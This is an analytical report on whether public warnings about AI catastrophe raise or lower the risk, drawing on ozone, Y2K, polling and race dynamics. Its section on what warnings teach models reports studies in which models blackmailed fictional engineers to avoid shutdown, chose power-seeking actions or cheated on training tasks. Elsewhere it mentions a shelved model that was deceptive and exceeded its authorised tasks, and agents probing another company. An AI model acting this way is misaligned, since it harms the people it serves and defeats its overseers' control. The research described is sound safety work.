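An all-things-considered forecast needs an estimate of how well people will respond to danger. Schubert's "sleepwalk bias" would make that estimate too low. His examples include Y2K, predictions that the world would run out of resources, and Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would do nothing to head off a revolution. He blames the bias on the confusion of warnings with predictions, and on the fact that it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will interrupt it.

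The ozone scientist Richard Stolarski, who worked on the simulation with Newman, seems to have made this error himself. He told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the Montreal Protocol to work so well and had been "pretty naive about the politics". His knowledge of the chemistry didn't help him predict how governments would respond.

Critics objected that Schubert had picked his examples from disasters that people averted. People failed to avert other disasters despite warnings. Fleets kept fishing for cod off Newfoundland until the stock collapsed around 1992, although inshore fishermen had complained for years that the fish were disappearing. Many people saw the Second World War coming. Epidemiologists had warned of a pandemic for decades before 2020, and most countries still ran short of masks. A fair test would collect every serious warning from a past year, without looking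 at what happened next, and then count how many of them people heeded in time.

Schubert accepted part of this. He claims only that the bias is one reason to lower a pessimistic forecast and that other reasons may outweigh it, and he doesn't think that people always avert the disasters they can see. He also guesses that forecasters vary their expectations too little from case to case. He thinks people are more likely to sleepwalk into disaster when they can't see the danger in time or can't do much once they have seen it. That makes the details of each precedent more useful than an average over all of them.

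The response to climate change has been only partial. Governments have signed treaties and built a lot of wind and solar power. But in October 2026 a UN report found the world on track for more warming than before, in part because the United States had abandoned its climate efforts, according to AP's *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). A forecaster who had assumed those efforts would last would have been too optimistic.

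The choice of precedent can matter as much as any technical question. The earlier figures were a 20 percent risk without a response and a 2 percent risk with one. With those figures, a forecaster who has ozone in mind and gives the response a 90 percent chance gets an overall risk of 3.8 percent, while one who has climate in mind and gives it a 30 percent chance gets 14.6 percent.

### Mueller's case that the alarms were baseless

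The political scientist John Mueller thinks so many predicted disasters never came because the fears were extravagant to begin with. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) treats AI's "10 percent chance of wiping out humanity" as the latest in a century of such fears. After the First World War, a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, largely because of chemical weapons, which armies then hardly used. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was moving towards nuclear war and that he did not believe "anything can be done to prevent it". Alarm about the rise of Japan, then China, then terrorism followed. Mueller suggests that alarmists turned to AI because they had run out of other threats.

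Schubert and Mueller would both lower a pessimistic forecast, but for reasons with opposite implications for governments. Schubert thinks the danger was often real and people's efforts removed it, which would mean the efforts have to continue. Mueller thinks there was little danger to begin with, which would make much of the effort unnecessary.

Some of Mueller's own examples don't support him. He is arguing about society's response when he credits the end of the Cold War to leaders who abandoned it, and when he agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". The fear of another European war wasn't baseless either, since the war came and killed tens of millions of people, although the feared gas attacks on cities didn't happen. Ozone doesn't fit his pattern because scientists measured the damage and found it was worse than the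 warnings had suggested.

The record is also weaker evidence against a 10 percent forecast than it looks. Mueller names about five dangers: chemical warfare, nuclear war, Japan, China and terrorism. If each had carried an independent 10 percent chance of catastrophe, there would still have been a 59 percent chance of avoiding all five. The list is strong evidence against Morgenthau, who treated catastrophe as certain, but it can't distinguish a 10 percent forecast from a 1 percent forecast. Any list of past warnings of human extinction can include only those that didn't come true, because nobody would be alive to record one that did.

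Mueller anticipates something like this reply. He complains that AI alarmists are "more cagey" than Morgenthau and will be able to say in ten years that they were 90 percent right. He is correct that humanity's survival would barely count as evidence against their forecast. That is a good reason to demand forecasts that can be tested sooner, but it doesn't show that the 10 percent estimate is wrong.

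### How AI differs from ozone and Y2K

| Feature | Ozone | Y2K | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible early damage | Yes, the Antarctic hole | Yes, faults in tests and early failures | Some incidents, but people dispute whether they point to catastrophe |
| Number of actors | Few manufacturers, many users | Millions of organisations, each repairing its own systems | Few leading developers, with others close behind |
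| Cheap substitutes | Yes, for most uses | Yes, corrected software | Partial: narrower or less capable AI |
| Deadline | None; damage built up over decades | Fixed and known | Unknown, perhaps within a few years |
| Agreement on the cause | Disputed at first, then nearly complete | Complete on the fault, not on its severity | Experts disagree about whether the danger is serious |
| Room for a second try | Yes | Yes, for most systems | Yes for accidents, none after extinction |

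The small number of leading developers favours a response more than any other feature of AI. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable systems, and even fewer make the advanced chips they need. Negotiators in Montreal had a similar advantage, because a few manufacturers made the chemicals used in millions of refrigerators and spray cans. The advantage may not last for AI, because building a system of a given ability gets cheaper each year.

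Early incidents may help too, though probably less than the ozone hole did. The hole was dramatic, measurable and far from where nearly everyone lives, and within a few years scientists could trace it to chlorine. But when an AI disobeys instructions in a test or causes a costly accident, experts will disagree about whether it is an early sign of losing control or an ordinary software fault.

The biggest economic difference between ozone and AI is the availability of substitutes. CFCs were a small part of their largest makers' business, and the same companies could sell the replacements. Highly capable AI is the main product of several of the companies that would have to give it up, and a government that fears falling behind a rival may not accept a weaker system as a substitute. Y2K was easier still to address than ozone, because a bank that repaired its software got most of the benefit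 itself. An AI company that slows down alone bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit, including any competitor that overtakes it.

Poorer countries faced a milder form of this problem with ozone, and richer ones paid them to comply. In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to continue the payments, with $695 million for 2027 to 2029, the Ozone Secretariat reports. Similar payments could help spread the benefits of AI to countries that agree not to build the most dangerous systems. They would do less to persuade a leading power that thinks its security is at stake.

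Cheating on the ozone treaty is also easier to detect than cheating on an AI agreement would be. After 2012, the concentration of one banned gas, CFC-11, began falling more slowly than it should have. Scientists traced part of the cause to new emissions in eastern China, mainly from Shandong and Hebei, according to *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*. Inspectors can find a large data centre from its buildings and electricity use, but they have no equivalent of an air sample to show what it is training. The ozone treaty's monitoring still covers some regions poorly, and its members failed to agree on new stations for them at the same 2026 meeting.

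Y2K's fixed date forced managers to budget for the repairs, whereas politicians can always put off dealing with a danger that has no date. Ozone depletion had no date either, but governments could take 13 years to get from the prediction to the treaty. If the forecasters who expect AI to automate AI research in 2027 are right, governments have far less time and would have to act while experts still disagree about the cause.

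The lack of a second chance with AI may matter most. The cuts in the 1987 ozone treaty were too small, some of the replacement chemicals were harmful, and the exemption for industrial chemicals relied on an estimate of leakage that proved too low. Governments strengthened the cuts within five years, but they didn't limit the replacements that warm the climate until 2016, and the exemption is still slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Governments could correct similar mistakes about fraud or cyberattacks in an AI treaty, but if the treaty exempted the kind of system that could escape human control, such a system might kill everyone before they could amend it.

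## Whether warnings about AI lower or raise the risk

A warning about AI can encourage people to build it, because a technology powerful enough to kill everyone also sounds powerful enough to win a war or dominate a market. The 1974 warning about CFCs gave nobody a similar reason to make more of them. The reaction function for AI may therefore slope up or down, meaning that a higher published forecast may raise the risk or lower it. If it slopes up, predicting disaster in order to prevent it makes it more likely. A forecast that gives a separate probability of disaster for each possible response depends less on the slope, but its publisher still has to know whether publishing it makes the safer response more likely.

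Most of the evidence comes from cases in which people acted after a warning but had other reasons to act. These cases only weakly suggest that the warning caused the action. The evidence is stronger if the people who acted cite the warning, or if their actions closely match its content. It is strongest if an experimenter varied the warning and measured the difference.

### Declarations, laws and a shelved model

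On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Eight days later the British government announced the first AI safety summit, which took place at Bletchley Park in November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at the summit that AI could do catastrophic harm.

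The statement was less influential than the dates suggest. Britain had announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had discussed existential threats with the heads of the same three companies six days before the statement was published. But Sunak quoted the statement in a speech a week before the summit, so it at least affected how he justified the summit. The summit's declaration did not require companies to do anything.

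The state laws are better evidence because of the risks they cover. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The catastrophic risks it lists are AI that gives expert help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, AI that commits cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and AI that evades its developer's control. General unease about AI would more naturally have produced laws about jobs, privacy or faked videos, so the people who had been warning about loss of control probably had some influence on this one.

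But those warnings were already public in 2024, when the same governor vetoed a stricter bill. SB 53 also sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so a legislator could vote for it without believing that AI threatens human extinction. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The Illinois law requires yearly independent audits of large developers starting in 2028, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first to do so. All three states acted before Coxon resigned, so his posts can't have caused these laws. Nobody has measured how much the laws reduce the risk.

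Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI was responding to measurements of one system, and would have had the same results if nobody had published a probability of extinction that month. Forecasts may have contributed indirectly, since companies run such tests partly because people predicted years ago that AI systems might deceive their makers. The uproar over Coxon's posts three weeks earlier may also have made a risky release more damaging to the company, though only the timing supports this.

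### The reaction to the autumn 2026 resignations

Politicians and executives responded to the September warnings within days, but only with statements, which are easy to make. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, said the country needed to "pump the brakes" until it had rules for AI, including mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for slower development. President Trump dismissed the warnings of extinction and kept AI development a priority.

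Pollsters asked Americans about extinction both before and after the resignations. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports the result of a Yahoo News survey from October 2025. In March 2026, YouGov asked about technology in general. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports an early-summer poll by the magazine The Argument. The Express Tribune describes a Politico poll taken the week after Coxon resigned, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared at the end of that month.

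| Poll | Date | What respondents agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News | October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov | March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico | 13 to 15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% |
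| Quinnipiac | 30 September 2026 (published) | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The polls' questions differ too much for the results to be good evidence of a change after the resignations, even though the two highest figures came afterward. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent might call it "moderate" without calling extinction "likely". The Yahoo News and Argument polls both asked before the resignations whether the end of humanity was likely, yet their results differ by 26 percentage points, which is more than the difference between the Yahoo News poll and either of the September polls.

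A comparison needs the same pollster to ask the same question twice. Quinnipiac did so with a broader question, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53 percent expected more harm, which Quinnipiac University Poll calls "little changed" from March 2026. This suggests that posts with more than 100 million views did little to change the public's general opinion of AI. The warnings could still have made people more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about daily life.

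Over a longer period, concern has risen mainly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds that the share concerned about this outcome rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll taken from 18 to 21 September. If worry about AI becomes a mark of party loyalty, another warning may do little to persuade a Republican government, and any law the warning leads to may last only until the next election.

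The public supports slower AI development. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. But in the Argument's poll, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25 percent thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI. Legislators face little electoral pressure from voters who believe AI may kill them but vote on other issues, such as the price of housing.

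Survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi give good causal evidence for one link in this chain, showing that headlines about catastrophic risk make readers more concerned about it. No comparable experiment has tested whether that concern changes votes or laws. The September polls also have another possible explanation, because AI agents were misbehaving in the same weeks. On the day the Politico poll came out, The Express Tribune also carried a story about rogue OpenAI agents that had probed another company, Hugging Face, for weaknesses before a major hack. People who read both stories may have been reacting more to the incident than to the forecast.

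### Fear as a reason to build

Some of the leading AI companies exist partly because their founders were afraid of AI. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two helped found OpenAI that year. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because of safety concerns, and argued that it was better to have cautious developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. In February 2023 Altman wrote that MIRI's Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

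This is stronger evidence of causation than any evidence that warnings led to mitigation, because it comes from one of the people who made the decision. It shows that warnings helped to create particular companies. Whether they also raised the risk depends on what would have happened without them. Google already had commercial reasons to build advanced AI, and its researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Without OpenAI, the technology might have arrived a few years later, with fewer companies competing to build it. There might also have been less safety research, since these companies employ many of the people who do it.

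Warnings can feed a race between countries in the same way. The best-known precedent is the letter Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, which told President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and hinted that Germany was working on one. At first the letter led only to a small committee, and a British technical report in 1941 did more to persuade the Americans to build a bomb. But fear of a German bomb drove many of the scientists who joined the project, although Germany never came close to having one and had largely stopped trying some years before the Americans built theirs.

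A study by RAND, a US research organisation, describes the competition between the United States and China to build AI that matches humans across most tasks as a possible prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. An example with invented numbers shows how a warning could change the result. Suppose each country would lose 100 units in a catastrophe, gain 10 by being ahead and lose 10 by being behind, and each country that races adds 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

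If China holds back, the United States gains 10 by racing and loses 5 in expectation from the added risk. If China races, the United States avoids a loss of 10 by racing too, and again loses 5 in expectation. The United States therefore races in both cases, and so does China. Neither gets ahead, and together they create a 10 percent risk of catastrophe that they would have avoided if both had held back.

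Suppose a warning convinces both governments that each racer adds 12 points of risk. Each then expects to lose more than it gains by racing, so both stop. But if the same warning also convinces them that AI is powerful enough to make the lead worth 15, both keep racing. In this model, a warning reduces the danger only if it raises the governments' estimate of the risk enough to outweigh the increase in what they think the lead is worth. A warning that AI could soon be powerful enough to kill everyone is likely to raise both estimates.

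There is little evidence that warnings of catastrophe are driving the current AI race. Trump dismisses the talk of extinction, so he is unlikely to be racing because he believes it. Forecasts that AI will bring decisive economic or military power are more likely to have contributed to the race, and companies make those forecasts for reasons unrelated to safety.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND argue that optimistic forecasts may speed up AI development and pessimistic ones may slow it down. "Optimistic" here means roughly that advanced AI is coming soon, whether or not it will be safe, so Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade counts as very optimistic. Besides affecting investment, optimistic forecasts can make regulation seem urgent, and pessimistic ones can make people complacent. For example, a forecast that AI will take 50 years can slow developers down while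 also removing the pressure to do safety research.

Sarma and colleagues count regulatory urgency among the things that may accelerate development, which is odd, because urgent regulation would more likely slow it. Their best evidence for acceleration is Moore's Law, which Gordon Moore himself called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the curve. Moore's Law set an industry's pace for decades, but it forecast capability. It isn't evidence about forecasts of catastrophe, which set no target that a company would want to meet. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same errors and reinforce them.

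### The charge that warnings are advertising

Critics also say that warnings of extinction help AI companies raise money. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that AI is extremely expensive and its business model is still speculative, so its makers need investors to believe that it will be the most powerful technology in history. In his view, warnings that AI could wipe out civilisation encourage that belief, and they also imply that it can do routine office work. He points out that researchers and executives called for a pause in an open letter in March 2023, and that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed.

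Coxon had denied the charge in advance, writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio answers that the denial doesn't matter much, because a sincere warning about a real risk can still help the sale, "intentional or not". This is a better argument than the accusation of bad faith, because a warning's effect on investment doesn't depend on why someone gave it.

The charge doesn't explain the motives behind the autumn warnings well. Coxon left the company whose shares he would have been promoting. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic but said that it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence, which would be an odd way to promote the company. Both described a danger that could lead lawmakers to restrict or ban the product. Airlines and drug companies don't try to attract investors by saying that their products may kill customers. The warnings also come from people outside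 the companies, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its risks.

Serazio's own research gives another reason for doubt. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment, in advertisements that show AI organising a book club or helping a child write a fan letter. In their paid advertising, then, AI companies present AI as useful. Investors, however, might be impressed by a danger that would put off a customer.

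Nobody has shown that warnings about AI increase investment in it. Anthropic went public on 19 November, ten weeks after Coxon's posts, in what the Associated Press called the biggest share offering ever. The warnings didn't scare investors away, but the offering might have raised as much, or more, without them. Investors could also see the company's revenue and try its products. The investment that followed the 2023 letter is hard to attribute to the letter for a similar reason, because it also followed the release of GPT-4 and the rapid spread of ChatGPT.

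The suspicion that AI companies use warnings as marketing affects how people respond to them. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe their own warnings, while 26 percent thought the warnings were meant to make AI products look powerful or important. People in the second group have no reason to support a law because of such a warning. If the suspicion spreads, warnings will do less to reduce the risk, while investors who take them as a sign that the products are powerful may respond as before. This is a reason for companies to leave forecasting catastrophe to people who don't own their shares.

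### What warnings teach the models

Warnings may also affect AI systems directly. A large language model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, including stories, papers and news articles about AI systems that deceive people and seize power. When the model is later used as an AI assistant, these depictions may influence its behavior. Researchers call the result *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where misalignment means pursuing aims that the developers didn't intend.

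*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reported the first controlled test. It compared four versions of a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One version was trained on the normal amount of text about AI. For the second, a filter removed most such text, including stories about evil machines, which affected about 9 percent of the documents. The other two were trained on the normal text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The AI systems chose badly in the documents for one version and well in those for the other.

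Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but useful for ends such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503, taken from textbooks, tested whether the effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, other situations |
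|---|---|---|
| Normal amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Normal, plus AI systems behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Normal, plus AI systems behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Because the researchers controlled the training data, these results are evidence of causation. Removing the text about AI lowered misaligned choices by 14 and 18 percentage points, so ordinary writing about AI did make these models behave worse. But the filter removed nearly everything about AI, from film plots to technical papers, so the result doesn't show how much of the harm came from warnings. Adding stories of bad behaviour had a small effect in the situations they covered and none in others. The 51 percent is close to the 50 percent a model would score by choosing at random.

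The harm mostly disappeared after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour then made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on normal data, perhaps because early exposure made the behaviour easier for later training to correct. Bad examples did more lasting damage when they came near the end of initial training. The benefit of the good examples lasted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on normal data. The model trained on good examples lost a few percentage points on tests of general ability.

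These models are far weaker than the best current ones, and the questions measured what they would choose in a written scenario, not what they would do with real tools. Training each version took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so Tice and colleagues could not repeat it to check how much the results vary by chance.

Anthropic has results from stronger models. In earlier tests, models across the industry had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's researchers believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in The Next Web, 2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, so when its model Claude met an unfamiliar situation in which it could act by itself, it relied on what it had learned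 from general text about how an AI behaves. In one test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which fits this explanation.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. This is good evidence that stories about AI can improve a model's conduct, but much weaker evidence that bad stories caused the original problem. A remedy can work without removing the cause, as aspirin does for a headache. Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, and they didn't train a model without the science fiction to test this.

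A third result concerns how a model interprets its own behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on their training tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between that kind of cheating and being a bad AI. The same paper reports Hubinger's concern that the problem may get far worse once models start to think of themselves as superhuman, because the existing text about superhuman AI, which now includes his own estimate of the risk of extinction, is so much more negative.

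Published forecasts of catastrophe, though, must be a far smaller share of what a real model reads than the synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the training data. The synthetic documents also described in detail what an AI did and why. A model can imitate a scheming AI character in a scenario, but a bare figure such as "10 percent" gives it nothing to imitate. Tice and colleagues based one of their test questions on a passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI works out how to make its successor loyal to itself. This side effect is therefore a greater concern for people who publish detailed scenarios than for people who publish probabilities.

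Developers can also counter the effect of warnings on models by adding examples of good behaviour to the training data, which worked much better than removing examples of bad behaviour. Tice and colleagues suggest that filtering may still be worthwhile for some technical material, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model tell when someone is watching. Otherwise, it would make little sense to stop warning the public about a danger just to protect models from text that developers can outweigh with good examples.

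### The net effect and how to estimate it

Nobody knows whether warnings have so far raised or lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe. Finding out would require estimating how much warnings change each kind of action, multiplying that by how much the action changes the risk, and adding up the results. In an invented example, a year of prominent warnings makes a strong law 10 percentage points more likely, and the law would lower the risk by 5 points, so this effect lowers the risk by 0.5 points. The same warnings also attract enough money and talent to make dangerous systems arrive two months sooner. Each month adds 0.1 points because safety researchers have less time, so this effect raises the risk by 0.2 points. Overall, the warnings lower the risk by 0.3 points. But if the law would lower the risk by only 1 point, the warnings would raise the overall risk by 0.1 points.

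The effect of warnings has probably also changed over time. In 2010 or 2015, few investors or governments thought that AI might soon become extremely powerful, so they could learn this from a warning, and the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI suggests that some of them acted on it. By 2026 they hardly needed a warning to learn that, whereas voters and legislators had only begun to act on the danger. A new warning therefore seems more likely to lower the risk than to raise it, even if the early ones did the opposite. This judgement depends on how much each audience still has to learn, and a warning that convinced a government that its rival was about to win the AI race could easily be an exception.

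An experiment could measure how warnings about AI change people's decisions, though not how those decisions change the risk. Researchers could randomly assign legislative staff, investors and engineers who are looking for work to read one of four briefings. The first would contain nothing about the future of AI, and the second would contain only a prediction that AI will soon outperform experts. The third would add a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and the fourth would also add ways to reduce that risk. Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of describing AI as dangerous from the effect of describing it as powerful, since real warnings nearly always do both. The researchers should then record decisions that have real consequences for the participants, such as where the investors put their money, which jobs the engineers apply for, and whether the staff get their legislators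 to sponsor a bill.

Share prices could provide another test now that Anthropic is a public company. In the hours after an unexpected warning, its shares should rise relative to those of other technology companies if warnings work as advertising, and fall if investors mainly expect new regulation. One warning would prove little, because other news arrives on the same day, but a few dozen might show a pattern.

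No experiment can expose one world to the warnings and keep them from another, so these studies would miss how governments react to one another. They also can't measure how much a law, a billion dollars or a lost month changes the chance of catastrophe, which is the second half of the calculation. Researchers would need separate forecasts of each of those effects from people who disagree about AI. If the total had the same sign whether they used the sceptics' forecasts or the concerned experts', it would be reasonable to rely on that sign.

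## What to tell policymakers

Some people hold a fourth view, that advisers should give policymakers no probability of AI catastrophe. Advisers should instead describe several possible futures and recommend policies that work tolerably well in all of them. People who hold this view may still think the danger is large, but they think nobody can measure it well enough for a government to act on the number.

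### The case against the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They start from the principle that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom. They argue that a forecaster's estimate of a 10 percent risk doesn't provide one unless the forecaster can explain how they arrived at it.

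Most risk estimates come from past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers. Its estimate may shift by 20 percent depending on which drivers it counts as similar, but that is accurate enough to set a premium. Forecasters have compared human extinction from AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but they can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

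A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them how often large ones occur. Scientists can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture. Forecasters have no comparable theory of how AI research and politics will develop.

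Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecaster's track record can show whether they are good at judging very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. Ordinary scoring rules penalise the second forecaster so lightly that luck on other questions hides the difference. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

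These enormous numbers assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores differ only on the rare events, and the luck on everything else cancels out. Roughly a thousand questions about events with a true probability below 1 percent would then be enough to detect exaggeration of small risks, and a forecasting platform could collect that many. Judging a thousand rare floods and strikes correctly would still not be enough reason to trust someone's forecast of human extinction.

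Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They deliberately leave out reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. That is a political view, and it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

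Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is less cautious than their argument. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but a reader of their essay objected that nobody can be confident about what raises a risk that can't be estimated. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked for policies that also do good if the risk is high, which is a harder test.

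### Policies for many futures

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe what such policies might look like. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They favour a broad range of defences, of which aligning AI systems is only one, and call society's resilience the most neglected. For example, a hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is safer against attacks by criminals, hostile states or AI systems, and nobody has to estimate how likely each kind of attack is.

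In their report for RAND, which language models mostly drafted under the researchers' direction, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure the scenarios they plan for. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and governments could treat AI the same way. Technical expertise inside government, the capacity to test AI systems, and forums for international talks would be useful whether highly capable AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Other policies make sense only if it arrives soon, so governments should tie them to triggers that anyone can observe. Suggested triggers include an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research.

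Sarma and colleagues don't reject probabilities, though. They object that officials who hear that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening learn little about whether a particular action would change that chance, so they want forecasters to answer conditional questions about different policies. Their view is closer to the second position than to the fourth.

How much a government can decide without knowing the probability of catastrophe depends mostly on what the policy costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. A law requiring independent tests of AI systems costs $50 billion and removes 30 percent of the risk, however large the risk is. The law is worth its cost if the risk is above about 0.17 percent, because 30 percent of 0.17 percent of $100 trillion is about $50 billion. A moratorium costs $5 trillion and removes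 70 percent of the risk, so it is worth it only if the risk is above about 7 percent.

People who put the risk at 1 percent and people who put it at 30 percent can therefore agree on the testing law without settling their dispute, but not on the moratorium. Policies that suit every estimate tend to be cheap. A government that hears only scenarios will find it easy to justify cheap measures and hard to justify an expensive one, even if the danger is great enough to justify one. The thresholds also depend on the value of what would be lost. They fall a long way if the government counts future generations, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager.

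Another difficulty is that choosing scenarios requires judging how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues recommend scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and challenging", and "plausible" is a judgement of likelihood. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a review for the US Climate Change Science Program, makes the same point about climate. Even an extreme scenario has to be likely enough, given how bad it would be, to deserve the time people spend on it.

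The review's example from Louisiana shows that planners can act as if they were certain when nobody states that judgement. Until Hurricanes Katrina and Rita struck in 2005, federal and state planners used a single scenario for the coast, in which the sea kept rising at its existing rate. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that the rate might double or quadruple during the century. The planners never published a probability for their scenario.

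### The quarrel over emission scenarios

Climate scientists have already argued about whether to put probabilities on futures that depend on human choices. In 2000 the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* presented 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The scenario team argued that it was impossible to say how likely any of them was, and that the full range described the uncertainty best (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004, *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*). Emissions depend on population, technology and politics, and the report recommends using scenarios for systems that are inherently unpredictable or poorly understood.

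The climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001) argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. Officials decide how much to spend on protection against a danger partly by its probability, and if experts won't estimate that probability, officials who know less will. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) defended the scenario approach in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replying that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely.

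The scenario team called its six main scenarios "equally sound" and said this did not mean "equally likely", but it didn't explain what it did mean. As Schneider had predicted, many later users invented the probabilities they needed, according to *Global-Change Scenarios*. Some counted scenarios, and others assumed that every level of emissions within the range was equally probable. Counting is especially poor because adding another high scenario to the set makes high emissions look more likely, even though nothing in the world has changed.

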